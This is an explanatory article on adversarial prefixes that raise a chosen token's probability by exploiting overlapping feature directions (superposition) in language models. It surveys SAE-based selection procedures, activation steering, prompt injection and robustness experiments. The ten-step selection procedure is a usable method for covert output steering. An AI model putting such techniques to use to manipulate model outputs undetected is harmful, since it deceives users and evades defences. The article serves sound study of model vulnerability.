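# Adversarial input prefixes that steer a language model's next-token predictions

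## Next-token prediction, features and the three kinds of inserted text

A language model is a program that takes text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An adversarial input prefix is text added before an unchanged prompt to raise the probability of a chosen word. The obvious method is to mention the word, but some prefixes work despite having no evident connection to it, and researchers have tried to find out why.

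Gong, Lai and Song (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*. Their prompt was the unfinished sentence "In the next weekend we will go to". Putting "(placement from placement)" in front of it raised the probability of "Paris" by 0.011, which moved the word into the model's ten most likely continuations. A pair of asterisks and a hyphen also entered the top ten, gaining 0.010 and 0.006 respectively, and "another" dropped out after losing 0.013.

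A gain of 0.011 is small. If the model picked its next word at random from these probabilities, "Paris" would turn up about once more in every ninety tries. The asterisks gained almost as much, so places were not the only thing the prefix made more likely. The term "adversarial" comes from research on inputs that people design to make a model err, but here it means only that someone picked the text for its effect on the output.

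### From text to probabilities

Models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict one token at a time. The target token is the one whose probability the prefix is meant to raise.

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe step by step. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of the internal state at that token's position. A stack of layers then revises these states. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, there are 32 layers and the state at each position has 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds two things to each state: the output of several attention heads, and the output of a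 feed-forward network. An attention head adds to position $i$ the sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

where $x_j$ is the state at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix of learned numbers, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward network, by contrast, works on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only route by which one position can affect another, a property that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. And since attention reaches only backwards, the last position is the only one with access to the whole input. The model's next-token prediction comes from the state there.

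A prefix occupies its own positions at the start of the input, so it can influence the last position only through attention, either directly or by way of the prompt's tokens. Because attention weights add up to one, any weight on the prefix reduces the weight on the prompt's words. Even meaningless inserted text should therefore disturb the prediction somewhat.

At the end of the stack, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last state into one score per token. These scores are the logits. The unembedding has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the product of the state with that token's column, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) puts it in its account of the same computation. A function named softmax then converts logits into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, its probability is

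$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

with the sum in the denominator running over the whole vocabulary.

If a token has probability 0.010 (an invented starting value) and a prefix raises its logit by 0.75 while every other logit stays the same, its new probability is 0.0212 / (0.990 + 0.0212), or 0.021, since $e^{0.75}$ is about 2.12. The gain is 0.011, the same as in the Paris example. The same logit increase takes a token from 0.50 to 0.68, a gain of 0.18. A change in probability is therefore a poor measure of the change in logit unless the starting probability is also known. It also doesn't show which logits the prefix changed. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so "Paris" can become more probable without any rise in its own logit if the logits of competing tokens such as "another" fall.

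Many experiments look only at the top-k predictions, the k tokens with the highest probability. Gong and colleagues count an attempt as a success when a token of the wanted type enters the top ten. This test is easy to apply, but a small change can be enough to pass it. In one example with GPT-2-Small, an early OpenAI model, the prefix "(team writers writers)" brought "John" into the top ten with a gain of 0.002. The tenth token may still be far less likely than the first, and a model that always outputs its most likely token would give the same answer as before.

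### Features as directions

An activation is any vector that the model computes while making a prediction, including the internal state at a position. A feature is a direction in these activations that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as place names or text in French, though the term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but they warned against committing to a definition too early.

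The idea that features are directions is more precise. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$, then the activation is approximately

$$a = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \ldots$$

where each $w_i$ is the direction of one feature. The best-known illustration comes from older work on word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" lands near "queen".

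The usual measure of how far two directions overlap is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Perpendicular directions are convenient because a measurement along one picks up nothing from the others. But a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a plane can have only two. If five directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.31.

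Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, which makes some overlap between their directions unavoidable. The overlap can be smaller in a space with many dimensions than in a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Elhage and colleagues therefore thought it plausible that networks use superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition, under which the directions must overlap and a decoder must be able to recover each feature's strength to within a stated error. Gong and colleagues use "interference" to mean the overlap between two feature directions, measured by cosine similarity.

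The word "polysemantic" in their title describes single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Superposition can produce such neurons, but so can rotation. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, turning both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Choosing prefixes by interference depends on the angles between feature directions, regardless of how individual neurons respond.

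### Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody hands the researcher a list of a model's features. The tool that Gong and colleagues use to estimate them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application to language models, among them Pythia-70M, an openly available model with 70 million parameters. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $a$ and computes a much longer list of strengths $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

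$$f = \mathrm{Act}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \bar{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here Act is a simple function that sets many of the strengths to zero, for example by removing all negative values. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following quantity small:

$$\|a - \bar{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|w_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the feature strengths and so pushes the SAE to represent each activation with few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct the activation perfectly without separating its features. Each $w_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix and, after rescaling to length one, serves as the direction of feature $i$.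 The interference between two features is the cosine similarity of their columns.

Gong and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 features each, for layers whose activations hold a few hundred numbers. To describe what each feature responds to, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the passages that activate it and write a short description, such as "references to locations". They compared such descriptions to judge whether two features are related in meaning.

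Both steps can go wrong. Shi and colleagues treat the decoder columns only as candidates for a model's features. This caution is justified because, on several common evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones. Relatedness in meaning is also a matter of degree. For example, "placement" contains "place", so a reader who knew that the target was a city might well see a link that a comparison of descriptions had scored as weak.

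### Three kinds of inserted text

Suppose that the target is a place name and the prompt is the sentence about the weekend. A high-interference prefix contains tokens that activate features overlapping strongly with the feature for places but differing from it in meaning. "(placement from placement)" is supposed to be such a prefix. The random baseline tests whether this overlap matters by inserting text that was not selected for any link with the target. If random text worked just as well, the disturbance caused by any insertion would be enough to explain the Paris example without overlapping features. Direct insertion tests how well the obvious method works, using a prefix that contains the target or other text that activates the target's own feature, such as a list of cities.

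Gong and colleagues also include text from features with a weaker overlap. They class interference of 0.5 or more as high and interference between 0.2 and 0.5 as low, so they can test whether the effect grows as the directions get closer. For place names, they found that high-interference text had a larger effect than random text but a much smaller one than direct insertion.

The comparison is valid only if the prompt stays the same throughout. One of their examples, with Pythia-70M, places the tokens "Court" and "Dat" both before the sentence and inside it. "Japan" gained 0.021, but the insertion also changed the sentence the model was completing, so it is not a prefix in the sense used above.

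### Activation steering and prompt injection

The same researchers also ran experiments without inserted text. In activation steering, the experimenter reaches into the running model and adds a chosen direction $z$ to an activation $A$:

$$\tilde{A} = A + \alpha z$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Gong and colleagues tried values from −20 to 20 and kept the one with the greatest effect. Steering requires access to the model's internals, while inserting text requires only the ability to enter it. Measuring how the inserted text changes a probability also requires access to the model's output probabilities.

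A steering result is not evidence about prefixes, because steering with a feature might succeed even when no short text that activates the feature has a noticeable effect on the answer. In steering, an experimenter can write the feature's direction straight into the layer at whatever strength works best. A prefix has to produce that direction through the model's ordinary computation, at strengths that actual tokens can reach, and attention then has to carry the result to the last position.

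The term "prompt injection" is confusing here because it has an established meaning in computer security, where an attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and a model that processes the document carries out the command as if its user had given it. Gong and colleagues use the term for simply putting tokens in front of a prompt. The prefix "(placement from placement)" contains no instruction, so a defence that looks for hidden commands would not detect it.

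### Where the question came from

The suspicion that overlapping features (superposition) make a model easier to attack goes back to Elhage and colleagues. They trained very small networks on artificial data and found that vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed. They were reluctant to say how much of this carries over to real models, and noted that there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

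In May 2025 Gong and colleagues studied the question in language models, where they knew of very little experimental work on it. They began with Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small because ready-made SAEs exist for the main components of every layer in both. They then used these two models to help select tokens, which they tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The revised version, *Signal in the Noise*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. It also emphasizes transfer more, arguing that patterns of interference shared by two small models can predict effects in larger ones. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

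An attacker also has different options with a language model than with a toy network. Elhage and colleagues could change every number in a toy network's input slightly, in the direction that did the most damage. Someone who writes a prefix for a language model has to choose whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token activates many features besides the one the attacker wants.

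## How overlapping features could carry a prefix to an unrelated word

The proposed explanation has four steps. First, a prefix activates some feature $j$, for example one for data types in programming languages. The direction of $j$ overlaps with the direction of the target feature $i$, here place names, so the activation also gains a component along $i$. Later layers respond to that component much as they would to a weak mention of a place. Finally, the unembedding turns their response into a higher logit for "Paris". This explanation doesn't require code and cities to be related in meaning. *Signal in the Noise* lists data types and locations as a pair that overlaps in several models.

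### One feature measured as another

If all feature directions have length one, measuring an activation $a = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \ldots$ along the target's direction $w_i$ gives

$$w_i \cdot a = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. The first term is the target's own strength, and the sum adds every other active feature, weighted by its interference with the target. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the sum stays small.

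Suppose the target feature is absent, so $f_i = 0$, and the prefix activates another feature with strength 4 and cosine similarity 0.3 to the target. The measurement is then 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, the same as if the target feature were present at strength 1.2. If the logit of "Paris" also rises by 1.2 and all other logits stay the same, its odds are multiplied by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.32. A probability of 0.010 then becomes 0.0332 / (0.990 + 0.0332), or about 0.032.

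All of these numbers are invented. The last step also assumes that the unembedding column for "Paris" points along the place feature, which may not be true, and that the prefix doesn't change the score of any competing word. Stevinson and colleagues give a small example with three directions in a plane. The currently favoured answer lies along (1, 0) and the target along (0, 1). A third feature along (0.71, 0.71) has a very high cosine similarity with the target, 0.71, but the same similarity with the favourite. Activating it raises both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If the third feature lies along (0.71, −0.71) instead, activating it raises the favourite's score and lowers the target's. A prefix feature therefore needs to overlap more with the target than with its competitors, which cosine similarities with the target alone can't show.

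Networks can also suppress small false readings. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how a layer can do this with a negative offset. It subtracts a fixed amount from each reading and sets negative results to zero. With an offset of 0.5, a reading of 1.2 shrinks to 0.7, while a reading of 0.12 becomes zero. Several overlapping features can still exceed the offset together when none of them would alone. The unembedding has no such threshold, so even a very small component has some effect if it reaches the unembedding directly.

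### Why text should steer less than an edited activation

Activation steering can add the direction of feature $j$ directly at the last position, but a prefix needs attention to carry it there. Suppose an attention head at the last position puts a tenth of its weight on the prefix, and its matrix $W$ leaves the direction unchanged. The feature then arrives at strength 0.4, and its component along the target is 0.12. This raises the target's probability from 0.010 to about 0.011.

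That gain is roughly an eighteenth of the gain in the first calculation, although the logit rose by a tenth as much. Real models have many heads in many layers, and their matrices can rotate a direction away from the target or amplify it, so the fraction could be larger or smaller than a tenth. The example does agree with the order of magnitude in *Signal in the Noise*, where inserted text had roughly 10% of the effect on the main measure that direct changes to the activations had. However, that ratio does not measure attention, because it also depends on the steering strength, which the experimenters had tuned.

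### Why training leaves the weakness in place

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, a study from the security company NCC Group, Wilkinson and Anley argue that training, which rewards correct predictions, removes false readings that cause mistakes, but only for combinations of features that occur in the training data. Very rare combinations cause very few errors during training, so training does little to make the network handle them well.

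Suppose, using invented numbers, that two features produce an error when active together, that this error adds 1 unit of loss, and that it happens once in a million tokens. Separating their directions would reduce the average loss per token by a millionth of a unit. Using the same space for another feature that reduces loss by 0.1 units once in every thousand tokens would lower the average by a hundred times as much. A network trained to reduce its average loss will therefore learn the extra feature and keep the overlap.

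Gorton and Lewis describe the same tradeoff as a difference between average and worst cases. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average over the training data, while an attacker looks for the input with the highest interference. They compare this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random signals that are mostly zero, but they don't cover signals chosen by an attacker.

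The argument is less convincing for a prefix that relies on a single feature, such as a list of data types. Data types are common in ordinary text, so training has had many chances to correct the errors they cause in predictions there. But training has rarely covered a list of data types followed by a sentence about the weekend. The unusual combination would therefore have to be that of the prefix and the prompt, and it is harder to say how much error training has left uncorrected in that case.

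### Making a digit classifier see a 5

Wilkinson and Anley tested their idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network computes up to 128 features from the image and then splits into two branches. One branch classifies the digit directly from the features. The other compresses the features into two numbers, expands them again and applies the same final layer. Only this second branch has to store the features in superposition. It was slightly less accurate on ordinary test digits, at 94.34% against 95.81% for the direct branch.

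Nearly 40 features shared the two-dimensional space. The features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0, so adding a 3 direction to a 0 direction gives a vector that points towards 5. The researchers built an image by adding the pattern that most excites one feature for 0 to the pattern that most excites one for 3. The compressed branch classified the image as a 5. They then drew a mixture of a 3 and a 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. Before compression, one feature for 0 and two for 3 were active. After compression, four features for 5 were active, and the compressed branch again chose 5. The direct branch leaned towards 3 for both images.

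The two branches differ only in the compression, so the demonstration isolates its effect, but it is very small. Wilkinson and Anley show two images and give no success rate, and 40 features in two dimensions overlap far more than features in a layer with thousands of dimensions. The digit classifier also receives the 3 and the 0 in a single image, while a language model receives a prefix as separate tokens.

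### Calculating the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues studied a task simple enough that the best attack has a formula. The input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A matrix $E$ compresses the input into $m$ numbers, and a second matrix scores each class $c$ by taking the dot product of these numbers with a direction $u_c$. If $k$ is larger than $m$, the class directions must overlap. An attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the input, and the attack succeeds only if the network's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same.

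To move the network from class $s$ to class $t$, the attacker wants to raise the score of $t$ minus the score of $s$. A change $\delta$ raises this difference by $(u_t - u_s) \cdot E\delta$. Among all changes of a given length, the best one is

$$\delta \propto E^{\top}(u_t - u_s)$$

The attack changes each part of the input according to how far that part's direction points towards the target and away from the current answer. It changes evidence for a third, unrelated class exactly when that class's direction overlaps more with one of these two than with the other. When the researchers forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

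They then ran projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the error, and compared its attacks with the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, against 0.00 for random directions. A 2026 replication used a stricter baseline, random changes that happened to fool the network, which had a similarity of 0.64 in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest. The search's attacks were still much closer to the formula.

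As Shi and colleagues note, the attack formula does not by itself establish that superposition causes the weakness. The formula holds for any linear network of this shape, including one whose class directions are all perpendicular. The replication confirmed this. With as many dimensions as classes, the search still found the predicted direction, but the attacks failed to change the answer.

Varying the number of classes per dimension provides better evidence. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack in the original study and the replication.

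| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robustness decreases from top to bottom in every column, so the replication supports the main trend. The sizes differ, partly because the replicators trained their networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 and used a stronger search, with five random starting points. Stevinson and colleagues also found that a wider network is more robust at the same crowding, for instance 59.0% against 31.0% at three classes per dimension. That conclusion seems less certain after the replication, where the two widths are equally robust at three classes per dimension and the wider network is less robust at two.

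The researchers also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted before the final scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an attack that made the classifier mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when the narrow layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

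Stevinson and colleagues take the flat line as evidence that the weakness is more than a general lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with accuracy on clean ones. But the flat line also means that reducing the overlap at this layer removed almost none of the vulnerability. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

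### How much vulnerability does superposition explain?

Gorton and Lewis go further and consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and expand them again, and varied how often each feature was active. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They also tested whether making networks more robust would reduce superposition, using adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples into the training data. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. Networks trained without it had about twice as much interference on average.

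They also tested a real model, the image classifier ResNet18. Nobody has a method for directly changing the amount of superposition in such a model, so they compared versions with different degrees of adversarial training and used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a stand-in for superposition. The more robust versions had lower error. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many SAE features as clean images, as expected if the attack pushes on many overlapping features at once. Images altered by a single-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many.

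These results don't show whether less superposition makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the effect of adversarial training in the small networks and traced it to the loss of fragile features. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features had 30 times the amplitude of the other 70, which an attack could easily swamp. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity tested, and superposition fell because the network had fewer features to store. The network could therefore be robust because it lost fragile features, and the reduced overlap could be partly a by-product. However, the experiment's design made the network likely to drop the weak features, because it lost little by doing so.

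A more direct objection comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They measure each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and compute an effective number of features,

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

which equals the number of features when all are equally active and is lower when a few dominate. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. If superposition caused vulnerability in any simple way, adversarial training should always lower it. In their experiments, which included ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it sometimes raised the effective number of features while making the network more robust. This happened on simple tasks with ample capacity. On complex tasks, or with little capacity, the number fell.

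The conflict with Gorton and Lewis arises partly because reconstruction error and a count of effective features are different quantities. Neither measures the angles between feature directions, and a network could store more features while keeping the important ones further apart. The dispute also matters less for prefixes than it might seem, because the mechanism needs only some usable overlap between a prefix feature and a target feature, which could exist even if most adversarial examples had another cause.

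### Interference weights

The evidence so far concerns small networks and image classifiers. A closer link to language models comes from Anthropic, where Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, examined the connections between features. If a layer compresses features $x$ into $h = Wx$ and the next step expands them with $W^{\top}h$, the effective connection between features $i$ and $j$ is an entry of the matrix

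$$U = W^{\top}W$$

Each entry away from the diagonal is the dot product of two feature directions, which is their cosine similarity if the directions have length one. Some of these entries are connections that help the network. Others exist only because the directions overlap, and Olah and colleagues call those interference weights. One way to tell them apart is to delete a connection and see whether the network gets worse, since deleting an interference weight does no harm and may even help.

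The same reasoning applies to the path from a feature to the logits, which is the part that matters for a prefix. In an earlier one-layer language model from Anthropic, each feature had a linear effect on every token's logit, up to a rescaling. Histograms of these effects resembled those of the toy networks, with many connections that had no evident link to the feature's meaning. Large models leave little room to avoid this. In Llama 3 8B the unembedding has more than 128,000 columns, one per token, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the columns themselves must overlap. (Overlap at this point is also the proposed source of entangled tokens, unrelated tokens whose probabilities rise together.)

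An interference weight from a feature to a token's logit would be a more direct guide to a prefix's effect than the cosine similarity between two features in a middle layer, because it already includes the last step from feature to output. But it would still be hard to isolate. Olah and colleagues found that useful connections and interference weights can have similar sizes, so a size cut-off does not separate them, and deleting each one to test it would take too much compute in a large model with millions of features. They offer the idea that interference weights help cause adversarial examples only as a hypothesis, and ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, with low confidence throughout.

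When they trained the same toy network twice from different random starting points, the two copies had matching useful connections but unrelated interference weights. Similarly, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks in their classification task carried over between separately trained networks only 5% of the time when the inputs were independent. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement. For a prefix found with one language model to work on another, the training text would therefore have to determine the overlaps, at least in part.

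### From toy overlaps to a language model

A layer with thousands of dimensions might have too little overlap to exploit. Wilkinson and Anley give a theoretical reason to think otherwise. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $D$ dimensions has a variance of about $1/D$, so the sum of one feature's overlaps with $n$ others has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{n/D}$$

If a network can tolerate a total interference of at most $\varepsilon$ per feature, a layer of width $D$ can store up to about $\varepsilon^2 D$ features. A wider layer would hold proportionally more features with the same total interference per feature. In their toy networks, the number of stored features grew in proportion to the width, up to 1,000 dimensions. The average worst overlap first fell to a cosine similarity of about 0.14, then rose to about 0.21 in the widest networks. They have no explanation for the rise.

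They then examined an actual language model, using a published SAE with about 65,000 features for layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model from Google. Across all features, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averaged 0.49, and the similarity to its 27th closest neighbour averaged 0.25. They infer that any four of a feature's 27 closest neighbours, each active at normal strength, could together imitate it, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.

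Chance overlap between unrelated features can't account for a mean of 0.49. By the variance formula, random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the smallest Gemma 2 model have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 65,000 random neighbours would stay below 0.1. The obvious candidate explanation is that the neighbouring features have related meanings. SAEs often split one concept into several features, such as features for different breeds of dog, and the features for two breeds may well point in similar directions. Wilkinson and Anley did not separate related from unrelated neighbours and say that this remains to be done. It would be unsurprising if the features for four breeds could imitate the feature for a fifth, and this would not help someone who wants a prefix with no evident connection to its target.

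*Signal in the Noise* reports that 85.5% of the interference values in one layer of Pythia-70M were below 0.1, which suggests that strong overlap is rare among feature pairs in general. This is compatible with the Gemma result, because a feature can be nearly perpendicular to almost all others and still have a few close neighbours. But random text will seldom activate a strongly overlapping feature by chance, so someone has to search for the pairs that overlap strongly.

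The remaining difficulty is that the four features would have to be active together at one position in one layer, but a prefix spreads them over several tokens. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that divides its attention equally among four tokens delivers each feature at a quarter of its strength. The four contributions, which at full strength would be 0.25 each and add up to 1, then add up to only 0.25. Different heads could each fetch one feature, or a single token could activate several, but Wilkinson and Anley say it is unclear how an attacker could make attention collect such an unusual combination. They left attacks on large language models to future work. The steering experiments in *Signal in the Noise* avoid this problem by using one overlapping feature at a time, which makes the choice of that feature, and of the text that activates it, more important.

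## Choosing text that activates unrelated features

*Signal in the Noise* describes how Gong and colleagues found overlapping features with different meanings, and text that activates them. For their two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, they took the SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE features and the texts that activate them.

### The selection procedure

The procedure compares only features from the same layer:

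1. Take each feature's direction from the SAE's decoder and scale it to length one.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini describe the feature.
3. Turn each description into a vector with text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
4. Group the features by the cosine similarity of these vectors. The method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every feature in a group of its own and keeps merging the most similar groups until no two are more similar than a cutoff. Do this with cutoffs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15.
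5. Choose a target feature and set aside all other features in its group.
6. For the features outside the group, compute the interference with the target.
7. Sample features from five ranges of interference: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.4 to 1.
8. From the texts that activate a sampled feature most, cut a short snippet containing the tokens with the highest activation. Reject snippets with tokens related in meaning to the target.
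9. Put the snippet, enclosed in asterisks, before an unchanged test sentence. Also try versions without the weakly activating words, or with inactive words added to keep the grammar intact.
10. Compare the model's predictions with and without the prefix, and record the best case.

The groups in step 4 are meant to keep features for closely related things, such as two breeds of dog, from counting as an unrelated pair. How well this works depends on the similarity cutoff. In a representative layer of Pythia-70M, 89.6% of feature pairs had descriptions with a similarity below 0.40, so that cutoff excludes only about a tenth of pairs. Only 14.0% had a similarity below 0.15. An effect that persists at a cutoff of 0.15 is therefore much better evidence about unrelated features than one found at 0.40.

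Gong and colleagues sampled 180 target features from Pythia-70M and 480 from GPT-2-Small, choosing only from features that had dissimilar partners in every range of interference. These targets were atypical, because few features have strongly overlapping partners. When they grouped features by interference instead of meaning, with a threshold of 0.4, the vast majority of groups contained a single feature. Someone who starts from a particular target word may find no unrelated feature that overlaps strongly with it.

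Step 10 makes effects look larger than they are. If ten versions of a snippet had random effects averaging zero, the best would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero on average. The recorded effects are therefore informative only when compared with those of other text that had the same number of attempts. The asterisks in step 9 may explain why a pair of asterisks entered the top ten in the Paris example, since models often repeat recent text from their input.

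For the larger models, the researchers instead chose a type of word as the target, such as places or numbers, and collected single tokens that activate interfering features in the two small models. They pooled these tokens and put them before the larger models' prompts, so the larger models needed no SAEs of their own.

### Sentences written for the target

The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test sentences. For each target feature, it wrote three unfinished sentences that grammatically required the feature's strongest token. For "London", one was "After a long flight, we finally arrived in". For the tests with word types, the researchers asked for about 1,000 sentences per type and received between 400 and 800. Each sentence was supposed to make the reader strongly expect a word of that type next. The researchers said they wanted to test each feature where it was likely to be active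 anyway, so that changing its expression would not damage the model's predictions much.

A prefix can promote a target word more easily when the word already suits the sentence, because the same logit increase adds far more probability to a token that starts at 0.01 than to one that starts at 0.00001. In a sentence that calls for a place, many cities will already be just outside the top ten, and a small logit increase can move one of them in. The experiments therefore test whether a prefix can influence which suitable word comes next. Their success rates can't be applied to arbitrary prompts, such as an arithmetic problem where "Paris" would be an unlikely answer.

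A sentence can also be too restrictive. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, studied this with BERT, an early Google model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. They put a single word in front of a sentence, for example "airplane" or "table" before "I want to become a ___", and looked at the probability of "pilot". Their measure was

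$$F = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{target after the related word})}{p(\text{target after the unrelated word})}$$

so $F = 1$ means that the target was twice as probable after the related word. They tested 2,112 sets of words, each with sentences of varying restrictiveness, which they measured by the probability of BERT's favourite word for the blank.

The related word helped most when the sentence left many options open, and the effect shrank as the sentence became more restrictive. In the most restrictive sentences, the related word often made the target less probable. "In the next weekend we will go to" can continue with a city, an article or "another", so it is probably one of the less restrictive sentences, where a related word helps more. Promoting a city other than Paris would be harder after a sentence like "The capital of France is".

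### What related words do by themselves

Psychologists use the term "priming" for the effect of one word on people's response to a later one. For example, people respond faster to "pilot" if they have just seen "airplane". Kassner and Schütze (2019) used priming to mislead language models in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk".

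In their largest group of questions, they took 7,034 facts that the model had completed correctly and inserted a wrong answer before each. A randomly chosen word, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___", made the model get 22.1% of them wrong. A word that was the right answer to another question of the same kind, such as "Somalia?", raised this to 48.3%. A wrong answer that the model had already ranked highly, such as "Prussia?", raised it to 59.9%. With 20 neutral sentences between that word and the question, the figure was still 41.2%. These words are examples of direct insertion, since each is the wrong answer that the model might give. But the results also show that a word can cause many errors without any sensible connection to the question.

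Both studies used BERT, which predicts missing words rather than the next one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews later work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Words that resembled their context had lower surprisal in both models, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.61 depending on the model and the measure of similarity. These are only correlations, and any good predictor should show them because real texts tend to stay on one topic.

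*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) is more informative because it set relatedness against plausibility. Models were worse at distinguishing a possible event from an impossible one when the possible event involved a word unrelated to the context and the impossible event involved a related one. In this case, larger models did little better than smaller ones and, if anything, got worse during training.

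Priming could also explain why a prefix works if the prefix is loosely related to its target. The model may have learned a faint connection that readers miss, and the prefix could then work the way "airplane" works for "pilot", only more weakly.

### Are the selected features unrelated?

Gong and colleagues checked this with two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They selected 459,229 feature pairs that had interference above 0.4, description similarity below 0.2, and a similar pair in the other small model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini received each feature's description and five texts that activate it, and classified the pair as related or unrelated. The instructions defined "related" broadly enough to include "boat" and "sand", because both suggest a beach.

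| | Pairs from Pythia-70M | Pairs from GPT-2-Small |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 answered "related" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5-mini answered "related" | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Both gave the same answer | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.408 | 0.221 |

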